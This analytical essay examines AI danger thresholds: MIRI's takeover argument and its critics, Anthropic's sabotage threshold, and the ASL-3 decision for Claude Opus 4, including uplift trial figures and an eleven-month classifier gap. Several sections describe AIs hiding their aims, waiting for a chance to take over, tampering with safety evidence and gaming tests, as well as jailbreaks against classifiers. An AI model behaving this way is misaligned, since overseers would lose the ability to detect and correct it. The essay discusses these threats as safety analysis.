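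Karnofsky's remedy for vague thresholds was to attach tests to them. He thought vague thresholds were good enough for the models of 2024, which did badly on easy tests and so were far from the threshold on almost any reading. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he favoured releasing imperfect frameworks early and improving them. For stronger models he proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run and use for key decisions, even if they were difficult and costly. In one example, a model would have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that succeeded might still not be dangerous in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous and act accordingly.

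A developer that announced such a test and its pass mark in advance would have much less freedom to decide afterwards what "significantly" meant. But in October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, and it later found its pre-set levels more ambiguous than it had expected. In version 3.4 it says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

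## The case that the real danger point cannot be located in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, think the problem is much deeper than the choice of tests. They worry most about an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of its own aims. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe what would make an AI that dangerous, but they don't believe anyone can tell beforehand which model will be the first to reach that point.

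### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and a period "after", when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

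MIRI's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, uses a hypothetical co-worker called Bob to illustrate the problem. To test whether Bob would make a safe dictator of their country, people could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. In the same way, an AI may behave well only while people can still stop it.

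Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over. MIRI replies that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick differs from one that sees a real chance. Researchers could also study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do, but they would depend on an untested theory of how its mind changes as it grows more capable.

MIRI compares this with Newton's physics, which passed a great many tests but fails at speeds close to that of light. Before Einstein, the only hints of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. MIRI imagines aliens who offer the Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists with centuries of successful Newtonian predictions behind them would have asked a regulator for permission to try, and MIRI doubts that a realistic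 regulator could have known to refuse. This is partly why MIRI wants people to stop developing more powerful AI, instead of asking an international body to decide when development is safe.

### Definition by outcome and definition by test

Yudkowsky and Soares define the dangerous level of AI as the level at which an attack by AI would succeed. But a developer's threshold is useful only if people can tell whether a model has reached it before anything terrible happens. Similarly, "the weight at which it collapses" is always a correct definition of a bridge's limit, but a lorry driver needs a figure in tonnes. Engineers can calculate that figure from the strength of steel without breaking the bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has a theory that would allow a comparable calculation for AI.

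In MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity as "flying blind, with no idea where the thresholds are". They use "threshold" to mean a point where a little more of the same ingredient produces a very different result. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, neutrons release more neutrons. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, fewer than one will remain after 500 rounds if each releases 0.98 new ones on average, but there will be about 20 million if each releases 1.02. Human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, which suggests to them that intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind. They don't know whether AI needs a similar increase in size to cross one, or a new design and a decade of research.

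Their main argument does not depend on such jumps. They expect the same outcome if AI overtakes people slowly, and say the possibility of a jump mainly makes it more urgent to act.

Their definition meets the first two conditions of the specification test because they stated it before any such AI existed and it concerns exactly the danger they claim. It fails the third because the only conclusive check would be to run an AI that could win. It also cannot trigger action in time, so they ask for action now.

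A definition by outcome also doesn't change when a new model comes out. If the model does no harm, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it came before the danger point. This protects them from the complaint that they keep moving the danger level, but critics can object that their claim is unfalsifiable.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People who see smoke often stay in their seats because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm gives them an excuse to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as such a signal before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He pointed out that two years before Wilbur Wright and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur thought it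 was 50 years away. The essay was about when AGI would arrive, and only indirectly about how capable a system must be to be dangerous.

*Let's build a fire alarm for AGI*, a LessWrong post, accepts that no alarm exists for the approach of AGI and proposes building one. Developers' thresholds are a similar project for a wider set of dangers.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people must align AI on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence. His examples of that level include an AI that could design tiny self-replicating machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble the ingredients. He considers the abilities in his examples sufficient for disaster but did not claim that they were the least an AI would need, so a developer that found none of them in its model could not conclude from his essay that the model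 was safe.

### The reply that capability is a continuum

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before AI becomes dangerous and the time after. They place Microsoft partway between a powerless agent and one that could easily take over the world, because nobody could shut it down like a simple tool, but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, resisting control in some circumstances and not in others, while people observe problems and fix them. They add that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and correcting the next version.

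Yudkowsky and Soares answered a similar objection with a story about people trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. It would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults would eventually "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They are right that the story illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. But AI systems that could defeat humanity don't exist either, so anyone who expects today's methods to work on them is also extrapolating.

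*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by a researcher who works on aligning AI, gives a more detailed version of the continuum reply. The author expects AI to pass the human level in different skills at different times, and people to use AI to strengthen their defences in the meantime. A misaligned AI would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which the author finds highly unlikely. If a catastrophe comes, the author thinks people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

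One commenter on that post replied that even if progress is continuous, people must still generalise from failures they survive to failures that would kill them. A second commenter gave the trivial counterexample that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of setting sometimes makes no difference, so the first commenter needs a reason to think that the change from survivable to fatal failures will.

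*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that slow progress can also produce a fairly sudden change in whether an AI takeover would succeed. Suppose an AI must complete 20 separate steps to take over. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, its chance of completing all 20 is about 1%. At 90% the chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. A seemingly modest improvement at each step takes the AI from almost certain failure to probable success.

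An AI with a 12% chance of success might try and fail, giving people the warning that the continuum reply predicts, but a patient AI would wait. Another commenter on the non-review described a case in which waiting would defeat the researchers. In this case, AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, but they need a much higher level to take over. Researchers could catch and study only the AIs that were bad at hiding, and would have to hope that their findings still held at the higher level. On this argument, having many intermediate stages helps only if researchers can find out what the AIs at those stages are trying to do.

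Defenders of the book also dispute what counts as another chance. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk Magazine*, compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people would have only one chance to deflect, even if earlier space missions had taught them a great deal. Likewise, a failed takeover attempt by a weak AI would give people useful information, but no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

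### What each side would have to show

Both sides agree that AI may become powerful enough to resist people, and that developers can learn something from working on weaker systems. They disagree about whether those lessons will still hold once an AI could resist successfully. Barnett and colleagues would have to show that badly aligned systems behave in ways that reveal the problem before that point, and that developers' corrections remove the unwanted aims rather than teach the systems to hide them. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 supports their position only in part, because none of those models had a realistic chance of taking over.

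Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show why an AI is likely to behave worse once it could defeat humanity. Experiments in which models behave worse when they believe nobody is watching would support that claim. They would also need evidence that such an AI would succeed. A review in Lawfare concludes that their book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

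The non-review asked what evidence from current models would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter would have been more hopeful if models failed almost none of their safety tests, or if researchers could completely explain how GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the models OpenAI released in 2019, works. Even so, neither result would probably have changed the commenter's overall view. Another commenter warned that researchers who concentrate on reducing a failure rate may mistake a lower rate for progress on the underlying problem. Evidence of how well people understand and control AI would help settle the dispute, but it doesn't identify a level of capability at which to stop.

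### Whether developers' thresholds concern this danger

Most of the public argument about thresholds has concerned people who misuse AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger from misaligned models, noted that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse. The four thresholds in the current policy divide as follows.

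| Anthropic's threshold | Who would cause the harm | Bearing on an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | People using AI | Indirect |
| New chemical and biological weapons | People using AI | Indirect, though a hostile AI could use the same skills |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI itself | Direct, at an early stage |
| Automated R&D | People or AI | Could bring the danger sooner |

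Yudkowsky and Soares also separate misuse from takeover. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses a weapon made with AI's help to kill a large part of the population. AI companies might then argue that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands and they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. So neither a disaster at the weapons threshold nor many years without one would settle the question about superintelligence.

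The misaligned-AI threshold comes much closer to their concern. Anthropic applies it to AI systems that "are highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these properties must make it plausible that the systems could carry out "sabotage leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" if someone directed them to, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, and those systems might tamper with the evidence about their own safety.

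This wording puts the threshold well short of the point at which AI could defeat humanity. The AI needs only a moderate ability to deceive, and the catastrophe may come later, perhaps through a different system. Yudkowsky and Soares would still place a model that barely met this description in the period before that point. The threshold also depends partly on how people use a model. A company could bring a model below it by removing the model's access to important systems, without making the model less capable.

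Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The developer could show that the systems lack the skill to do it unnoticed, that they are closely monitored, or that they have no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but concedes part of MIRI's argument by making no guarantee, because AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

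Anthropic's published estimate of this risk has risen. Bowman and colleagues judged it very low but not fully negligible for the models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic still called it very low in February 2026, in a report organised under the heading "Sabotage". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating to low on August 14, 2026. According to a news report carried by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

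Anthropic's change of rating from very low to low did not move the threshold. The threshold describes which systems need a safety argument, while the rating is Anthropic's estimate of how much danger remains. Barnett and colleagues could cite the new rating as a case of a developer noticing a problem while it is still small. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a series of such small changes, which people will be too used to by then to find alarming. In their view, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage so far is a poor guide to how close the danger is.

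### Who has to name a danger level

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, but they don't specify how capable. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy would make their warning more precise only if they endorsed those thresholds. Hubinger and Karnofsky argued for company thresholds, so critics can fairly judge their case by them. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to halt frontier development now, whether or not their models have reached any threshold.

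MIRI's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* also argues that AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to the warning signs they have already received, probably because they don't know what to do about them. After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires and materials. MIRI says that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. On this view, developers have a way to measure danger but no safeguard they know will work. Anthropic's classifiers offer some protection against customers who want weapons, but they were not designed to stop a superintelligence.

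Researchers at MIRI have proposed limits of their own, based on computing power instead of ability. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, with governments lowering the cap as training methods improved. In the book, he and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. *Contra Collier on IABIED* puts the price of eight such chips at over $200,000, and Collier notes that companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, well below outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

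These limits are far easier to check than a phrase such as "significantly help", because an inspector can count chips. But they don't mark the point at which AI could defeat humanity, and they aren't presented as doing so. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that people could keep using existing tools such as ChatGPT under the ban. The limits work like a speed limit outside a school, which the authorities set low because they can't predict which journey will end in an accident. A critic can still ask why the limit should be eight chips and not 80, and the answer depends on how much caution people think the danger deserves.

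A limit on computing power also has to fall over time to keep ruling out the same models. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the computing power to produce the same model, so a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Yudkowsky explained in advance why the limit would have to fall, so governments that followed his plan would not be moving the danger level to suit a new model.

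### The objection that capability does not measure danger

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system, and they can demand evidence of reliability first. They expect that an AI that pursued its instructions in bizarre and harmful ways would fail at minor tasks long before anyone put it in charge of important ones. They similarly argue that a model writing a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is advertising a product or stealing passwords, so its writing ability doesn't determine how much harm it does.

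If they are right, a danger level stated only in terms of capability will be wrong in many settings. The same model could be harmless as a writing assistant and dangerous as the unsupervised manager of a power grid. The non-review similarly predicts that a catastrophe would require a combination of intelligence, misalignment and "unmonitored powers". Anthropic's misaligned-AI threshold partly allows for this, since it covers only systems that have people's trust and access to sensitive assets. The weapons thresholds describe what a model could help people do, but not how well society could stop them.

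Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable AI doesn't need anyone to give it power. In Yudkowsky's 2022 example, the AI gets onto the internet without permission and hires someone who doesn't know what the work is for. Restrictions on access protect people only while an AI lacks the capability to get around them. On this view, skill at breaking into computer systems matters more to a takeover than knowing how to make a known weapon, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack.

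## What the ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4 shows

Unlike the argument about an AI takeover, the threshold for known weapons already has a test case. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Perrigo (2025), covering the launch for *Time*, called it the first real test of Anthropic's policy. The company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons.

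### How Anthropic reached the decision

The rule then in force, as Anthropic summarised it in the launch announcement, required stricter protections for a model unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the weapons threshold to release it under ASL-2. But that model had improved on tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and the company expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. After the release, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model the stricter protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before a model needed them and to start finding their faults. It put its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet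 and offered outsiders rewards for getting past them.

Anthropic then tested Opus 4, which did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests. Some of the outside experts who tested it found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-4 but not the need for ASL-3. On launch day it said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections. It promised to keep testing, and said it might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

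Once Anthropic could not place Opus 4 sufficiently far below the threshold, releasing the model under ASL-2 would have broken the company's policy. Anthropic called the move to ASL-3 a precaution and pointed out that the policy allowed it to protect a model more strictly than it was sure was necessary, but this description understates what the policy required.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Most of the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic left testing on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons to government partners. It also withheld some of its biological results and pass marks as too sensitive to publish, though it shared the full assessment with its outside testers.

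The test closest to the threshold's wording was a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources. Anthropic chose this comparison because the internet is the easiest alternative for someone without a model. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

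The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the internet-only average to get an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53 times on the same rubric. All participants made critical errors.

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged its result too close to the limit for a rule-out. That caution was reasonable because the groups were small and Anthropic gave margins of 11 to 13 percentage points on the averages. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 63 ÷ 22 = 2.86 times,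 which is over the limit.

No model could have reached the upper level in this trial, because the internet-only group scored 25% and an uplift of 5 times would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic gave an alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since it would have required a score of 105%. If it means a score of 80%, the group with Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

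Few other developers had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic ran several other biological tests and set a level for most of them. Most of these tested the models alone, without human participants.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
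|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
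| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Approaching it |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Complete the whole task at least once | Failed | Failed |

The results were mixed. On one virology task, Opus 4 passed the level Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold in, though this was its best score in five attempts. On the weapons questions, it scored far below the level and slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18. Anthropic put little weight on that test because it thought the human grading was unreliable. It also discounted the questions with images, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts on them.

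Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models. Anthropic asked them to judge, without a pass mark, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

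### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 4 on the same day and came to the opposite conclusion. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was well below 2.8 times and only a little above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Deloitte specialists noted some improvement, but not enough to increase harm.

Other evidence was less reassuring. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so neither result could rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation when a score fell between 50% and 80%, but the company instead observed that the model was still below 80%. The policy required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and a score that fails to show a crossing doesn't establish that. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic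 released. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the verdict.

Anthropic also relied on the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it knew that when each model is compared with the last, gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important line. It warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing a test for the higher weapons threshold.

The decision on Sonnet 4 is still defensible, because the planning trial came closest to a direct measurement and the model was not near the limit. But it depended on which tests Anthropic trusted most. Requiring a rule-out on every test would have put both models under ASL-3.

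### What changed for users and for security

Under ASL-3, classifiers checked users' conversations with Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests by mistake.

Anthropic focused its classifiers on blocking universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a subject, rather than on hiding single facts that anyone could look up. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that it chose this focus because a novice would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. In a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be easier to beat.

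Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its most sensitive systems. The weights are a very large file, so the limit would slow a theft and give the company more time to notice it. Anthropic designed the controls mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, under a security standard whose scope it had changed eight days earlier.

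### Whether Anthropic acted on a level it had named

Defenders of thresholds can say that Anthropic named a danger level and acted when a model approached it. Critics can reply that nobody showed Opus 4 had reached it. If doubt about whether the model had reached that level was enough to trigger the protections, both would be right, and Anthropic acted at a lower level than the one it had written down.

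The timing supports the defenders of capability thresholds. Anthropic had described the danger 20 months before it released Claude Opus 4, and it had the stricter protections in place on the day of release. OpenAI had done nothing like this with GPT-2.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that its failure to rule out ASL-3 led to the precautionary decision. But in its separate account of the activation, it wrote that it had decided after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to protect its next leading model. The test results on Opus 4 can't have caused a decision that came before them. They may have obliged Anthropic to carry out its plan, and Anthropic could have dropped the protections if the scores had been very low.

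This is still close to Karnofsky's hope that thresholds would make companies start building protections early. On this view, the threshold served more as a deadline for having protections ready than as a warning that the model was dangerous. The classifiers' narrow focus on biological weapons fits that explanation, because general caution about a powerful new model would not explain a focus on one subject.

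The decision tested Anthropic's resolve only mildly, though. The classifiers added only moderately to the cost of running the model and blocked a narrow class of requests, and the company could still release its best product. The decision therefore provides little evidence of what Anthropic would do if reaching a threshold required a pause.

### Whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold

Anthropic did not claim that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3. The company wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was "uncertain and not yet empirically established". So anyone who cites the ASL-3 decision as proof that AI reached a dangerous level in May 2025 is claiming more than Anthropic did. The decision also doesn't confirm a forecast, because an if-then commitment doesn't predict when a model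 will cross a threshold.

The results also did not show that Opus 4 was safe without the protections. The planning trial could help rule out the capability or leave the question open, but it could not show a crossing because its fivefold level was unreachable. One virology score reached the level set for that test, and Anthropic said only that the result increased its concern. Anthropic had to weigh that score against weaker results elsewhere, and it never published a formula for combining them.

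The release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 did not settle the question Anthropic had left open in May. Anthropic's policy required new threshold tests only if a model was notably more capable, which meant at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* records that the new model met neither condition. Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily, but it did not have to revisit the question.

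In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse that looked back at its 2025 models. The company judged that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). This judgment about experts does not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, which concerns novices. Anthropic said that it had aimed its 2025 safeguards mostly at novices.

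### Where the working line lay

If Anthropic acted on doubt, the results for the two models roughly show how much doubt it took. In the planning trial, an uplift of 2.53 times contributed to stricter protections and one of 1.70 times did not. Judging by that trial alone, the level at which Anthropic would act was between those figures, below the 2.8 times it had called acceptable.

When measurements of a model's capabilities are imprecise, the burden of proof is supposed to make the developer add safeguards before those measurements show that the model has reached a threshold. The measurements of Claude Opus 4 were rough, so applying ASL-3 protections before that point was the cautious choice.

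The decision does less well on the specification test, because outsiders could not have worked out the lower line in advance. Someone who knew only the planning result and the limit of 2.8 times would have wrongly expected Opus 4 to stay under ASL-2. Someone who knew only the virology results and the rule-out level of 50% would have wrongly expected Sonnet 4 to move to ASL-3. Anthropic reached its verdicts by judging the tests as a whole, and "sufficiently far below" limits that judgment little more than "significantly help" does.

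Anthropic also applied the threshold more narrowly than it was written. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company's own tests and its first classifiers dealt only with biology. Anthropic said it was most concerned about the weapons with the largest consequences, such as those that could start a pandemic. The published results did not show whether Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a chemical weapon.

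Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model falls short of a threshold on a technicality but obviously poses the kind of risk the threshold was meant to capture, he expects the developer to act as though the model had crossed it. The Opus 4 decision fits this cautious expectation. He also expects a developer to change a threshold, or find some way round it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He would still prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to rationalise when they are in a hurry to release a model.

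### From doubt to a working assumption

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic no longer treated it as an open question whether its best models had crossed the threshold for known weapons. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (CB-1 is the newer name for this threshold), but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. In August, Webull reported that the company said it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic rated the remaining risk from these weapons as low.

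Treating a model as having an ability is different from finding that it does, but this matters little in practice because the same protections apply either way. That probably also reduces the incentive to settle the matter, since a long and expensive trial proving that the model had crossed the threshold would not change what Anthropic has to do. A trial proving that it had not could let the company remove its classifiers, but that result becomes less likely with each more capable model.

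Anthropic could not rule out a crossing in May 2025 and assumed one by June 2026. The published record does not show which model first crossed the danger level, or when. This hardly matters for deciding whether to apply protections, but it makes it hard for critics to compare the predicted danger with what happened afterwards, because the comparison has no clear starting point.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

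Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the protections had not covered one large group of users. Like other developers, it pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers for training. According to The Next Web, which gives the fullest account, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms these contractors used between May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the classifiers, and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

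The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody had a record of requests that the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many could not have screened out even the kind of person whom the threshold for known weapons describes. Anthropic thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

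This was in effect an exemption from the classifiers for people Anthropic had not checked. In May 2025, the company had described a manual process for granting exemptions, in which it examined an organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules. It had considered the abuse of such exemptions and thought it unlikely given its safeguards. The contractors bypassed that process, so they did not need to abuse an exemption granted through it.

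Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from testers whose job was to attempt misuse. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a random 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

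The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, sets out the reasoning that someone would need repeated help over weeks to get meaningfully closer to a weapon.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. If 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges, each had about 2,660 on average. The total must have been spread unevenly, and much of it was probably routine work, but many contractors had the long access that Anthropic's account of the threat requires, even if each conversation was brief. Mowshowitz adds that a person stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. Anthropic had already acknowledged in 2025 that a novice might quickly get a useful plan from a model and carry it out without further help.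 Its own planning trial had measured uplift after no more than two days. The search of the transcripts is therefore better evidence than the length of the conversations, although it depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests.

This qualifies the claim that action followed the threshold. Anthropic did what it had promised for the public from the day it released Opus 4, but it did not apply the central protection for the contractors until the following April. For most of that time, its published account gave outsiders no reason to suspect an exception. The fourth condition of the specification test requires only that action follow, but a critic who accepts Andreessen's advice to watch what people do would want to know whether the safeguards were running.

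The gap suggests that a developer can believe it has met a commitment when it hasn't. It is poor evidence that Anthropic was insincere, since the company appears to have made a mistake and then published it. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar ones it did not know about. Mowshowitz concludes that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak.

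The mistake also affected Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms, where the classifiers were still off. In August it raised the February rating to low.

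## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

The third condition of the specification test is that other people can check whether a model has reached the danger level. Anthropic came closest to meeting it in its first policy, which named some tests and a pass mark in advance. The company gave up that approach after 13 months.

### From fixed tests to a written case

Since version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic has chosen its tests when it has a model to assess. Version 2.0 also required it to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold. Outsiders then had to judge whether that case was convincing, whereas under the first policy they could ask whether a model had passed half of a set of tasks.

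Anthropic reported on its first year under the policy. It had replaced the sample tasks for self-copying with others that it thought measured the same ability better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In one subject, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, and its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, so a low score might have understated the model's ability. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

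These are good reasons not to freeze a test. A developer that had to keep using a bad test would learn less about its models and might publish a reassuring score that it didn't believe. But when a developer picks its tests after it has the model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it left out a test because it was uninformative or because the result was awkward.

### The zone of ambiguity

The verdicts remained unclear under the more flexible rules. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

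Easy tests work well for ruling out a dangerous capability, but only until models start to pass them. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses can't guide a novice through making one. A model that answers them all may still be unable to give that guidance, just as a learner who passes the written driving test may be unable to steer, so a pass is little evidence either way.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model in February 2026, had reached that stage. Anthropic reported that it scored 0.912 on a long virology task for which the company had set the ASL-3 level at 0.8. The model got 48.3% on virology questions with images, against 22.1% for human experts, and beat the human level on all four parts of a test of general laboratory biology. Anthropic was still significantly uncertain about how much risk the model posed, because it didn't know how skilled a real attacker would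 be, it had to test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, and experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people struggle to learn from text.

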